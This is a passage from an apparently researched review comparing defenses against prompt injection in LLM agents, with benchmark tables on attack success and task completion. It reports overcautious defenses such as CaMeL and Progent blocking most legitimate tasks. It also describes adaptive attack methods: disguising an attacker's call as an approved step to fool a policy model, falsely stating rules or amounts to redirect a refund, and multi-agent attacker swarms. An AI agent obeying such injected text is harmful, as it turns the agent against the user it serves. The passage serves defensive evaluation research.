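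There are reasons to be careful with these results. AutoDojo shares authors with ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, although PIGuard's poor score suggests that they didn't simply favour their own work. To save money, they refined the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with an open model writing the policies and plans, then measured success with GPT-4o writing them. An attacker who refined the attacks against the GPT-4o setup might do better. AutoDojo also has to return a newly written injection even if an existing one worked better, so a real attacker could succeed against Progent at least 8.2% of the time by using the standard attack.

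The same defenses add less protection when the model is already more resistant. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defense, AutoDojo succeeded in 7 of 389 cases. DRIFT reduced this to 6 and lowered utility from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent reduced it to 2 and lowered utility to 63.2%.

With GPT-5.4-mini, 7 attacks got past CaMeL, all in the travel suite. A likely reason is that one of the attacker's goals there is to get a hotel recommended, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent.

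### A second adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tried to break Progent by attacking the model that updates its policy. Their adaptive injection made the attacker's action look like a harmless, already approved step, to try to get Progent to add it to the permitted calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, whose security tools also check actions outside the model, so they had some interest in seeing this approach succeed.

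The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's policies. The team used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times:

| Condition | Banking | Slack | Office | Average attack success | Average utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 27.1% |
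| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall. The team suspects that softening the injection to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey it. If so, the 2.6% is partly due to a weak attack. The attacker also wrote the injection by hand and didn't revise it after seeing failures, which makes this a weaker test than AutoDojo.

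The office suite doesn't help compare the defenses, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defense. Averaging only banking and Slack gives 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task and caused the agent to fail more than half of the Slack tasks it would otherwise have completed.

### Open-ended tasks and CaMeL's zero

In most AgentDojo tasks, the agent can work out its sequence of calls from the request. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of the 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks require this. They cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, take about seven steps on average, and combine with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attacked cases.

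Each task also includes at least one outside instruction that the agent needs to follow. For example, a shop may refuse a payment until the agent fetches a one-time code from an email. A defense that ignores every outside instruction can do well on AgentDojo, but here it fails the user. These are the results for three models:

| Defense | GPT-4o: utility | GPT-4o: attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: utility | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: attacks |
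|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% | 33.3% | 3.1% |

Utility here is measured without an attack. Progent had difficulty writing accurate permissions for more than 30 tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost all useful actions. DRIFT had higher utility because it can change its plan.

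CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. *AgentDyn* attributes this to CaMeL writing its program before it sees any data, so the program can't include a step that only a later email reveals. But CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools. Ma and colleagues, whose team overlaps with AgentDyn's, left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies. The zero score could therefore reflect missing policies as well as the fixed program.

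Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for their own benchmark and labelled each field of every tool result. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 13.3% of tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent. Good policies therefore probably wouldn't be enough to make CaMeL perform well on AgentDyn, though the tasks and models differ. None of these studies ran CaMeL on AgentDyn with every call permitted, which would show how many of its failures are due to the fixed program alone.

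AgentDyn's test conditions also made the tasks harder for CaMeL. The agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so AgentDyn instructed them to finish every task without asking. This removed the user approval that CaMeL relies on when a policy blocks a call.

The zero doesn't apply to all provenance tracking. When Ma and colleagues ran ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43.3% of tasks, close to the undefended agent's 46.7%, while AutoDojo's attack success fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. As they describe it, ROPE checks where sensitive arguments came from, so it seems to avoid CaMeL's main difficulty with open-ended work.

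### Attacks that change only a detail

In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence, which the agent also has to read, supports a refund of $1,074.99. The agent should issue a refund either way, so the attacker does not need to add a new action.

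In all 90 cases, the request either settles the targeted detail or names the source that does. This makes them easier in principle than the plumber's forged invoice, where the only source is false. The team then varied how the attacker argued for the same wrong result. Some injections gave the agent a new objective, while others misstated a rule, the meaning of a figure or the current state of affairs. Averaged over five models, some of the results were:

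| Defense | All attacks | New objective | False claim about the current state | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's text filter alone | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

ARGUS requires each consequential call to be supported by the request or by content it doesn't consider anomalous. CaMeL stopped the most attacks, reducing attack success by a factor of 13, but it also reduced task completion by a factor of 7. Much of its protection may come from rarely getting as far as the refund.

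For two of the models, the team also counted how often a defense blocked a call that already contained the attacker's change. Progent blocked 8 of 116 and DRIFT blocked 3 of 57, none of them through its intent judge. This is weak evidence against intent comparison, because DRIFT consults the judge only when the agent departs from its plan, and a refund with the wrong amount still follows the plan. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a judge that compares every call with the request, as Task Shield does. Such a judge would at least have the instruction to use the order record.

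### How well current models resist by themselves

The newest models often do not follow injected instructions, even without an external defense. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

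Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded much more often when attackers could try repeatedly. On coding tasks, the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks people devised in Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. For a much harder test, the researchers ran an attacker built from 16 cooperating agents against the newest Google model. The agents share notes and successful ideas, and can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while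 the model is booking a tutor.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the success rates were:

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary attack. The attack goals were harmless, so they would not trigger any training to refuse harmful actions. The Gemini models also ran without their usual outside protections, and few attackers could make hundreds of attempts against the same scenario. The trend is still worrying, because Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three weaker Gemini attackers for 150 attempts, but an attacker as capable as Argon succeeded.

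This weakens the case for a burdensome check against crude attacks, since the model may already stop nearly all of them. The case for some outside check remains strong against a capable attacker, and the way these attacks work favours provenance tracking. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon was especially good at making the attacker's call look like a necessary part of the user's task. That framing could also mislead an intent judge that reads the same text, but it wouldn't change the text's provenance label.

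A more robust model could also be a better intent judge, particularly if it doesn't see the untrusted text. But a model can resist injected commands and still believe a false claim. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, describes better resistance to indirect injection but notes that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at rejecting authorisation claims it can't verify.

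### Direct comparisons, and the ones still missing

A small experiment in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two families directly. It gives different checkers the same proposed calls, so differences in agent behavior can't affect the result. On 20 attacked and 20 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a simple provenance check let through 75% of attacks and allowed every harmless task. A stricter check modelled on CaMeL stopped every attack and allowed 75% of the harmless tasks. The paper's own system, which checks arguments against the user's intent, matched the stricter check on both measures.

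In another 40 attacks, a trusted document contained a passage of outside text. The simple provenance check let all 40 through because it labelled the whole document as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues predict this kind of labelling failure, and labelling each passage separately might prevent it. The calls were fixed in advance, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would recover after a call is blocked, or whether an attacker could adapt.

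*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense, 2.5% with CaMeL and 20% with MELON. CaMeL's utility was only 27.5%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 40 cases, so MELON probably did worse than no defense by only one case. On the original benchmark cases, no attack succeeded, even with no defense, because the model was recent.

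A defense's results can depend as much on its implementation as on its design. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work in a command shell and tested each with five models, using 200 matched cases per model. In nine of the ten comparisons, the change in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance. Progent also reduced utility by 64–75% on three of the four models tested for utility. These results apply to the adapted versions, but a company would have to adapt either system in a similar way to use it with its own tools.

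Wang and colleagues compared eight defenses on tasks where the agent has to rely on what it reads. None combined high security and explainability with high utility and low delay. Checks on the agent's actions could raise its running cost to as much as triple the baseline.

None of these studies compares a separate intent judge, such as Task Shield or AlignmentCheck, with FIDES or ROPE using the same agent and an attacker who adapts to each defense. AutoDojo's attacker does adapt, but its ten defenses don't include such a judge. The replay experiment tests both kinds of check, but without a working agent. FIDES allowed no successful injections, but its test used a fixed attack and unusually accurate labels, so its resistance to an attacker who looks for labelling mistakes is largely unknown.

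A fair test would use the same recent model throughout and give both defenses the same trusted information, such as a list of saved payees. It would need many more requests like "Deal with whatever the plumber's email asks", since Ma and colleagues found only four across three of AgentDojo's suites and twelve in AgentDyn. It would also need to include false details as well as injected commands, and count how often each defense asks the user for help. Otherwise, a system that refuses the plumber's payment and one that asks a sensible question about account C could receive the same score.
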